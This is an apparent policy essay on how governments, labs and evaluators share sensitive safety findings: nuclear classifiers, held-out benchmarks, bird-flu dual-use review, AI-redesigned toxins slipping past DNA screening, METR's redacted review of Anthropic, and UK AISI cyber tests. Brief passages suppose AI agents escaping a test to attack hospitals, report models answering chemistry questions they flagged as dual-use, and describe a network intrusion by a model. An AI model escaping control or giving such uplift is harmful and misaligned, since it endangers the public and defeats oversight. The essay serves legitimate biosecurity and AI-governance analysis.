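Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". Adopting it was voluntary. Requiring the NNSA to take part makes sense, because another company would need the agency's feedback as well as Anthropic's method. It also means the safeguard can spread only to companies that the agency has the time and willingness to work with.

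Political disputes can interrupt this cooperation. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported in March that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. The dispute was about military uses of Claude, not the classifier, but an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Without the NNSA, Anthropic could keep running its existing classifier but couldn't find out whether the indicators were still adequate.

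### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has faced a similar problem with safeguards for the weapons themselves. A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon to prevent anyone from detonating it without the right code. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American bombs on allied aircraft with very little to stop the allied crews from using them. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

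Americans would also be safer if Soviet weapons had locks, since a Soviet officer acting without orders might start a nuclear war. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, publicly described the idea at a conference in Michigan, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it. He could explain why a weapon should have a lock without explaining how to build the American one.

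Later locks were harder to share. Because engineers built them deep into the warhead to make them hard for a thief to bypass, a full explanation might reveal how the warhead worked or how to defeat the lock on a stolen American weapon. Sharing also raised strategic objections. A rival with better locks might feel safe spreading its weapons among more units or keeping them ready to fire, and helping a new nuclear power could look like approval of its arsenal.

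In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with some rivals and withheld it from others. He argues that sharing complex technology takes more than a common interest in preventing accidents. It also requires long contact between scientists who trust each other enough to discuss how their systems work, whereas a government can pass on a simple idea in a speech.

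| Country | What the United States shared | What it held back | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea of a coded lock | The detailed design | Few, because the idea was useful by itself |
| Russia, 1990s | Equipment and expertise for protecting weapons and nuclear material | Warhead designs | Secrecy on both sides, which years of joint work reduced |
| China, 1990s | Some exchanges between laboratories | Help with the locks | Fear of revealing warhead designs, then allegations of spying |
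| Pakistan, 2000s | Training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites | The locks | Legal limits and Pakistani distrust |

The country receiving safeguards can have security concerns too. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping to secure Pakistan's arsenal. Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. They couldn't rule this out without understanding the technology, which the Americans didn't want to explain.

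With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effects of complexity and politics. Relations with Russia were unusually good in the 1990s, so cooperation might have worked for that reason alone. The 1962 speech supports Ding's argument better, since the idea reached the Soviet Union even though relations were very poor. The NNSA classifier also fits his account. The list of indicators may be fairly simple, but producing and testing it took more than a year of contact between government experts and company staff.

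### The US and China channel for AI incidents

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Judging by the evidence from nuclear weapons, such a channel should work best for simple warnings.

Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents escape from a test and begin attacking American hospitals. The Chinese government could tell American officials when the agents escaped, which network addresses they are using and how to block them. None of this would reveal how the company trained the model. American officials could check the addresses against the hospitals' own records, so they wouldn't have to trust the company much.

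A warning about a jailbreak would be harder to send. If the same technique works on both countries' models, describing it would help the other country's engineers fix their models, but it would also help that country's hackers attack the sender's. The sender could fix its own model first and then disclose the technique. Or it could disclose only that a serious jailbreak exists and which kind of safeguard it defeats, which might be enough for a competent laboratory to find it.

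The channel would be least useful for safeguards that developers have to build into a model. China's leading models often have open weights, so a user who downloads one can run it without a separate classifier. Removing dangerous nuclear documents from the training data would be a more lasting protection. But to help with the removal, the NNSA would have to tell Chinese developers which material to remove, which would reveal what the United States considers sensitive. The law also severely restricts sharing Restricted Data with any foreign country. China already has nuclear weapons and experts who could write their own list, so American officials could encourage the practice without supplying one, much as McNaughton did with the locks.

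### Tests that developers can't see

A held-out test is another way to share part of a finding. The testers publish or report a model's score but keep the questions secret, so that developers can't train a model to pass. With an ordinary safeguard, the company also doesn't learn the secret behind it, but it gets a tool rather than a score.

DualChem is a chemistry test released in October 2026. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing tools, developed it with CAISI under a partnership that began in 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. The test has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesizing chemicals. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are realistic, and their answers could help either a legitimate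 chemist or someone making a weapon. Many older tests instead use openly harmful requests, which a model can easily learn to refuse.

Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. The models often rated the seriousness of the questions differently from the experts. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but the results didn't show this.

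The finding about refusals is probably more useful to developers than the accuracy scores. It identifies a general weakness in how models weigh risk against benefit, which a developer can work on with its own questions. The accuracy scores measure knowledge of chemistry, not uplift. Small differences between them don't mean much, because with 600 questions, random variation alone can shift a score near 50% by about four percentage points in either direction.

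Keeping the questions secret makes it hard for developers to challenge results they doubt. If experts got 30 answers in the key wrong, a model could lose up to five points and its developer couldn't show why. Scale could release a few retired questions, report scores by topic, and let an independent chemist check disputed answers. Biologists have proposed a similar arrangement for sensitive data, with more access for people who pass stricter checks.

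Held-out questions can also leak during a test if the company's servers record them. Even without the testers' answer key, a capable developer could write its own answers and train on them. Ownership is another concern because Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. An agency that relies on DualChem should know who at Scale can see the questions and whether any of those people also work with developers.

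NIST started a broader evaluation platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that it would use "exclusive data" to grade models in selected areas. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). The tests mainly measure how well models do useful work, so a good genomics score wouldn't show that a model was safe. But the same approach could support tests for dangerous capabilities, with a public agency holding the data instead of a company that developers might partly own.

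### Dangers that aren't on the list

A sanitized tool works best when experts already understand the danger and can describe its warning signs without giving away the secret. It can mislead its users about a new danger, because a conversation that a classifier doesn't flag could be harmless or could involve a method that nobody put on the list. A test whose 600 questions all concern known chemistry has the same problem. Permissive action links had a comparable limit, since they could stop an officer from using a weapon without authorization but could not stop a president from ordering an attack because of a false alarm.

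The problem grows as models improve. The NNSA developed its indicators after testing the Claude models of 2024 and early 2025, which were far less capable than those of late 2026. A newer model might combine public facts into an approach that the older ones couldn't have suggested and the indicators don't cover. Retesting the classifier on the old prompts wouldn't reveal this gap, because the detection rate would still be about 95%.

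The best way to find such gaps is to repeat the expensive first step and let weapons experts question each major new model freely in a classified environment. They could then tell the company whether the existing indicators still cover what they found, even if they couldn't explain what was missing. If the indicators fell short, the company could restrict the model's nuclear answers more broadly while the NNSA prepared a new list. Some students and reactor engineers would temporarily get worse answers, but the new method would be harder to obtain without the NNSA having to reveal it.

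## Dual-use review in biology

Biology has no equivalent of the law on nuclear secrets, so a scientist who works out how to make a virus spread more easily can normally publish the method. Other scientists may need the method to check the result or prepare a vaccine. Such work is called dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also help someone cause harm.

Governments try to control dual-use research in biology by reviewing projects before they are funded or before a journal publishes the results. Reviewers who read a proposal can still change or stop the experiment, but they have to guess what it will show. By the time they can read the result in a finished paper, the scientists, their colleagues and the journal's referees already know it.

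### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. It rarely spread between people, and scientists didn't know whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals. That year, two teams altered the virus in secure laboratories and found that the altered virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*.

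The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research, according to a 2012 statement by its director, Francis Collins, but no federal policy yet required anyone to review such work for misuse before it began. By the time officials considered that risk, part of the result was public. According to Tiki-Toki's *H5N1*, an online timeline of the dispute, Fouchier gave a keynote talk at a flu conference in September 2011, and *New Scientist* then wrote about how easily someone might engineer a pandemic. Fouchier informed the NIH and the Dutch government around the end of that month.

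The NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. MDedge reported that the board objected mainly to the methods sections. It wanted the public to know how severe the danger was, and that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but not how to make the virus that proved it.

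The board could only recommend this. The research was not classified, and Directive 189 generally left unclassified research of this kind unrestricted. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said the journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. In January 2012, leading flu researchers voluntarily began a 60-day pause on similar experiments. The pause was extended and lasted a year, until 40 of the researchers declared it over, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*, a report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service.

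### The details nobody could deliver

Health officials in countries where H5N1 was infecting poultry had the best claim to the details, because they could look for the mutations that helped the virus spread in samples from farms and markets. To share the information with them safely, someone would have had to decide who qualified, vet applicants in many countries, send the material securely and stop recipients from passing it on.

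The US government never built such a system for the two papers. The idea faced legal and diplomatic obstacles. If an agency held the details, for example, someone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and sending them abroad might require an export license. Flu surveillance also depends on countries sharing virus samples, and Indonesia had stopped sharing its H5N1 samples in 2007 because it believed richer countries were taking most of the benefits. A US decision to withhold what scientists had learned about the virus would have made that complaint more persuasive.

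In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together the two researchers, health officials and other experts. They concluded that redaction was unworkable for these papers because nobody could build a distribution system quickly enough. They preferred to publish both in full after a delay.

### The board changes its mind

The board met again in closed session on March 29 and 30. It read revised manuscripts, questioned both authors and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

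The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not help someone cause harm in the near term. They also saw more value in the papers for disease surveillance than they had in December, and worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses did appear to spread through the air and remain about as dangerous as the original strain. They doubted that surveillance programs could use the results soon, and warned that attention to laboratory mutations might distract from more important natural ones.

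This disagreement was partly about values, but much of it was about what Fouchier's experiment had shown. Eighteen experts read the same manuscript, heard its author and still disagreed about how dangerous his virus was. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because the board had also relied on unpublished data and a classified briefing. The December recommendation looks weaker in hindsight, since the board made it before the authors had clarified their results. A reviewer who must decide quickly about an AI finding could easily make the same mistake.

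The whole board still wanted a way to give sensitive research to people with a legitimate need for it, so the vote didn't reject redaction in principle. The majority urged the government to develop such a system quickly. It also said that *Science* should not add any information that would help someone build a virus that was both lethal and easily transmissible.

Fouchier still couldn't publish, because the Dutch government said that sending his revised manuscript to an American journal counted as exporting sensitive technology and required a license under European Union rules. Fouchier replied that the rules exempted basic scientific research, but he applied under protest and received the license in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, at least eight months after the original submissions.

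Fouchier's employer challenged the license requirement in court. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 because Fouchier had received his license and no longer had a stake in the case. That left the main legal question open. The question matters for redaction because an export rule can apply to private sharing as well as publication. If the journals had cut the details and Fouchier had sent them privately to a laboratory in Vietnam, he might have needed a license for that too.

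### Fifteen years of changing rules

The United States announced its first general policy on dual-use research on March 29, 2012, while the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) was meeting. The policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. A 2014 policy made universities responsible for reviewing such work as well.

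Much of the later debate concerned gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Most such mutations are harmless or useful, so regulators have repeatedly tried to define the dangerous ones.

| Date | Rule | Research covered | Who first spotted a risky project |
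|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First dual-use policy | Federally funded work on 15 pathogens and toxins | Funding agencies |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Mainly the NIH |
| December 2017 | Health department review | Proposals likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen | The funding agency |
| May 2024 | Combined policy, in force from May 2025 | A wider range of pathogens and experiments | The researcher, then the university |
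| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Potentially dangerous gain-of-function work | Funding agencies and grant recipients |
| July 2026 | Current policy | Dangerous work with any biological agent | The researcher, in writing |

The 2014 pause followed accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. The government stopped new funding for the covered experiments and asked researchers to halt existing ones voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework for reviewing proposals for such experiments before funding them.

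By 2021, reviewers had examined only three projects under that framework. The low number is poor evidence that few scientists proposed dangerous work, because reviewers saw only the projects a funding agency sent them, and the agency had an interest in supporting research it had already judged to be good science. In 2023 the GAO found that the department had not explained how likely a dangerous outcome had to be before a project needed review. The department also kept the reviewers' names secret.

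The 2024 policy replaced these separate rules with one system and gave universities a year to prepare. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the policy took effect. The order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The White House missed that deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

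### The position in December 2026

The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment. If a project only has the potential for such an outcome, a new independent body must review it before an agency may fund it. The review should normally take no more than 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.

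Applicants must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either category, and their institution must confirm the answer. Those who break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for new federal life sciences money for up to five years.

Officials had until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to give universities detailed instructions. It is unclear whether they met those deadlines. Universities have until January 16, 2027 to form their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system is in place. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to treatment.

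Even some supporters of stricter control dislike the wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to the same article. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it would discourage infectious disease research in general. Lipsitch's criticism is hard to answer because the policy bans work with a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome but allows review of work that "could potentially" lead to one. Two competent reviewers could easily put the same flu project in different categories, so whether the researcher faces a 90-day review or a ban could depend on the reviewer.

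### When should the review happen?

The NSABB argued in 2012 that reviewers should identify dual-use problems early, and certainly before a manuscript is ready to publish. The bird flu papers support this, because both teams set out to learn whether H5N1 could spread between mammals. A reviewer could have seen the danger in their proposals and asked who would receive the details if it could. There would have been time to design a system for distributing them, or to decide that the experiment shouldn't go ahead without one.

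Early review works less well when the result is a surprise. In 2001, Australian scientists who were trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus much deadlier. A reviewer reading their proposal would probably have approved it. The 2026 policy therefore requires scientists to keep checking their work, and to stop and report within 24 hours if it may have entered the banned category. But by then the result already exists, and the policy leaves the decision about what to publish largely to journals, which "could consider" a stricter review than usual.

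The 2024 and 2026 policies also depend heavily on researchers to flag their own work. Researchers may be reluctant to do so because it can lead to a long delay and perhaps a ban. They may also miss the danger, because people tend to see the benefits of their own experiments more clearly than the risks. Under the 2026 policy, the funding agency also checks researchers' statements about whether their work is dangerous, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative statements each year. This is an improvement, but at least three quarters of the negative statements would still go unaudited.

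The policy is harder to apply to privately funded research because the government enforces it mainly by withholding money. A university that takes federal life sciences funds must tell its main funding agency each year about risky projects that someone else pays for. A biotechnology company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although ignoring them could affect its eligibility for federal funds later. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law.

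The government still has no general system for distributing withheld details. The 2026 policy requires researchers to plan how they will handle sensitive information, and their plans may include warning a journal before they submit a paper. If the journal then cuts the methods section, a health official in Cairo who needs it would have nowhere to request it, just as in 2012.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA orders

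Researchers at Microsoft ran into a similar problem in 2023 and arranged their own distribution system. Scientists who want to make a protein usually order its DNA from a specialist company. Many of these companies use screening software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wondered whether AI design tools could change a toxin's sequence so much that the software would miss it, while the protein kept its shape and perhaps its effect.

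In computer tests, the pair generated thousands of variants of the toxin ricin and asked two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to check them. The variants mostly got past the existing filters, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

Horvitz and Wittmann had begun the work for a biosecurity workshop in October 2023. They could have presented it openly there, but instead shared it with a few trusted contacts. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that a White House biosecurity official held up the draft and told them, "You probably don't want to distribute this." Horvitz and Wittmann also alerted the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries. A team from the suppliers, the software makers and other organisations worked confidentially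 on a repair for ten months.

The team decided whom to tell by asking whether the person already had the skill and tools to reproduce the experiment within a few hours. If so, keeping the secret from that person would achieve little. This rule is sensible for deciding which experts can help, but less useful for deciding what to publish, since some of the people who could reproduce the work might be dangerous.

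### What the patch achieved

For the full study, the team used three openly available AI models to generate 76,080 sequences based on 72 proteins of concern, mostly toxins. They sent the sequences to four developers of screening software. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that the tools at first missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences, and that each missed a few percent after the repair.

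*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports the best-known figure. The final versions of the screening tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that a computer analysis had rated more likely to work. This is an average over several tools, so a DNA company that uses only one may do better or worse. It also applies to single sequences, so someone who submitted many variants would have a better chance of getting one through, though dozens of flagged orders would attract attention.

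The team didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knew how many would have been toxic. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), a separate and openly published study, tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins in a laboratory. These often had the right predicted shape but didn't necessarily work. The researchers concluded that the design tools of the time couldn't reliably keep a protein working and also evade screening. The flaw in the screening software was therefore real, but less immediately dangerous than the first test suggested.

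*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) later examined whether customers could evade the repaired tools by ordering a redesigned gene in short pieces. Two of the four tools reliably caught pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and alternative versions of the other two did better than the originals. The 2024 US screening framework asked for screening down to 200 nucleotides, and recommended 50 from October 2026. But all four tools compare orders with known sequences, so they would fail against a working protein that had very little in common with any natural one. The team judged that current design tools were largely unable to produce such proteins, and urged developers to find other screening methods before that changed.

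### Tiered access through IBBIS

The team delayed publication until DNA companies had widely adopted the patch. The Tech reports that *Science* then rejected the first version because its description was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work. Bird flu research had posed the same dilemma, since instructions detailed enough for a scientist to check the work might also let a criminal repeat it.

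The solution was to publish the paper in October 2025 and keep the sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva nonprofit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement. Data and code fall into tiers by how hazardous they are. People who want access give their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes nondisclosure terms. The rules also allow IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed, and provide for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this permanently.

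The NSABB had asked the US government for a very similar system in 2012. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally accept tiered access for hazardous information. The 2026 follow-up study, by the same team, also keeps its sensitive data with IBBIS.

IBBIS is not entirely neutral about these data, because its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, helped write the study, and Microsoft funded the program. An applicant who wanted to show that the study was wrong would need permission from an organisation connected to it. Microsoft's description includes no deadline for a decision and no right of appeal. The patch is also limited, because screening is voluntary and some laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on site.

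The Microsoft team also had an easier problem than the bird flu researchers. A software patch could repair the flaw, a small group of companies could install it, and most people who needed protection never had to see the dangerous sequences. No patch could stop a transmissible flu virus, and the officials who needed the details worked in dozens of countries. The study is strong evidence that private distribution can work when there is a repair and only a few organisations must install it, but much weaker evidence for findings without a repair.

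### Could this kind of review work for AI?

The 2026 biology policy hardly covers AI findings. It exempts purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, though it applies once someone seeks federal money to make or alter a computer-designed biological agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor how AI is changing biology, but the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). An AI company that spends its own money to test whether its model can help make a pathogen would usually fall outside the policy, both because the work is computational and because no federal agency pays for it.

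Copying the process for AI would also be difficult because biology works on a much slower schedule.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Bird flu papers, from submission to publication | At least eight months |
| Microsoft's confidential repair | Ten months |
| Review under the 2026 biology policy | 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases |
| US government access to a covered frontier model before its release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
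| Lag of open-weight models behind closed ones on cyber tasks | Four to seven months |

A 90-day review would last three times as long as the government's access to a new model. If developers took ten months to fix a cyber weakness in secret, an open-weight model might have the same ability before they finished. Withholding a method also protects people for less time than in biology, because anyone with an internet connection can try to rediscover a jailbreak, while repeating the bird flu work required a secure laboratory and rare skills.

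Review before funding has no close equivalent in AI either. The bird flu teams knew which ability they were trying to give the virus, but a company that trains a general-purpose model is trying to improve many abilities at once. It may learn only from later tests that the model can break into networks or help with a laboratory procedure. A reviewer who saw only the training plan would therefore have no basis for objecting to one large model and not another.

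Evaluators plan their tests and often use the same test on many models, so reviewers could examine each test once, before anyone runs it. For a study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, they could ask who will keep the transcripts, how dangerous the answer key is, and who should hear first if the model proves very helpful. This review might take two months, but when the next model arrived, evaluators could run the approved test at once and send the results to recipients who had already been vetted. Reviewers would need to meet again only if something unexpected happened, such as a model finding a method that the test's designers hadn't thought of.

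The biology policy's audits could also be useful for AI, because AI companies decide for themselves which of their results are worrying. An outside evaluator could repeat a random sample of the tests that a company had reported as harmless, but would need the same version of the model. If a company reported 40 such tests and had misjudged four, an evaluator who repeated ten would have about a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four. If the company had misjudged only one, the chance would be 25%. Audits would therefore be better at exposing a careless company than at finding a single mistake.

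The length of a review should depend on what the company can still change after release. With a closed model, the company can add a filter or restrict access later, so a short review followed by close monitoring may be enough for most findings. If tests showed that an open-weight model gave real help with making a pathogen, the developer's only effective protection would be to delay the release or remove the ability first, and a 90-day review would be worth the delay.

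## Publishing findings with redactions

After a review, a company or agency must decide how much of the finding to publish. If it cuts text, readers must judge the conclusion without all of the evidence. The publisher can help by marking each cut and giving a reason, or by letting an outsider read the full text and say whether the cuts matter. It can also publish how severe a danger is without the method behind it, or delay the details until they are less harmful. METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 used several of these checks, but readers still had to take a great deal on trust.

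### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. If a company's models help build their successors, dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner than governments and defenders expect.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study ran from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic also showed METR training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore examined Anthropic's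 records, and the company could decline individual requests.

METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, which they did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it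 was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### How much readers can check

| Question | What METR published | What readers can't check |
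|---|---|---|
| Has progress sped up? | A benchmark index rising 1.9 times as fast as before | Internal evidence that also supported the estimate of about two |
| Is AI the cause? | A rough judgment that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up | Some of the evidence for and against other causes |
| Will something slow it down? | Its overall conclusions about risk | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

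The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The 95% confidence interval for the speedup runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analyzing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A reader with only the published evidence can be fairly confident that progress sped up, but much less confident that it doubled. The estimate of about two therefore depends heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

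METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its own team wasn't unanimous about the estimate, and another expert might have read the same evidence differently. This weakens the check an outside reader provides. If Anthropic had let a second group read the unredacted material and reach its own conclusion, the public would have learned how much depended on METR's judgment, without seeing any more of the evidence.

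The most serious omission is probably the analysis of bottlenecks. A speed-up that will soon run into a shortage of computing power is much less worrying than one that will continue, and governments need to know which to prepare for.

### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports about its models. METR read both the public version of the August 2026 report and a private version. The two differed in a way that readers of the public version could not have noticed.

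The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

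Anthropic's sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader might reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. Marking redactions wouldn't have helped, because the doubt was replaced with a smoother sentence, and only someone who has read both versions can detect that kind of change.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current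 ones. The timing suggests the review had some influence, though Anthropic may have been planning the announcement anyway.

METR's verdict also came late, on November 5, almost four months after the date of the models it concerned. Anthropic had newer models by then. The delay makes the review much less useful as a warning, though it matters little for the historical record.

### Reports with nothing blacked out

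A company can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of a report instead of redacting it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarized. METR did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

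METR did find problems with what Anthropic had included. METR (2026) explained in May that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too vague to show much about risk. METR said that from the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reader would have been wrong to assume that an unredacted report was complete.

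When redactions are minor, a short list of them can reassure readers. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, a reader asked what it had removed. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, listed details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report, and said that none of these cuts had affected the conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a similar statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The companies could approve which private evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control.

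The reliability of these statements depends on the reviewer's access and independence. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR has accepted no payment for its evaluations. But it still needs companies to invite it back, and a reviewer who objects too strongly to redactions may lose the chance to see the next report. METR also acknowledged, after a 2025 pilot review of an Anthropic report, that its methods would not be reliable against a developer trying to game them.

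Sharing the full text with an outside reader also creates a security risk, because someone could steal it from them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk seems worth taking for a report on research speed, but a reviewer of a pathogen protocol should probably read it on the company's premises and take nothing away.

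### A government report on a serious capability

UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra show how much a government can publish about a serious cyber capability. UK AISI released the results in December 2026, the same year the US administration restricted what CAISI could publish about American models.

UK AISI's Zero Energy range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the range with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (UK AISI, 2026) says the designers modeled likely threats, had the network's security design reviewed, and expected the range to resist AI models for some time.

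All 11 of GPT-6 Astra's completed runs succeeded, as did all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing power. UK AISI put the model's median cost at $168.

A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so 12 successes out of 12 don't prove that the model always succeeds. But the difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to a company deciding whether to improve its defenses. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, is more informative because it shows how quickly the danger grew.

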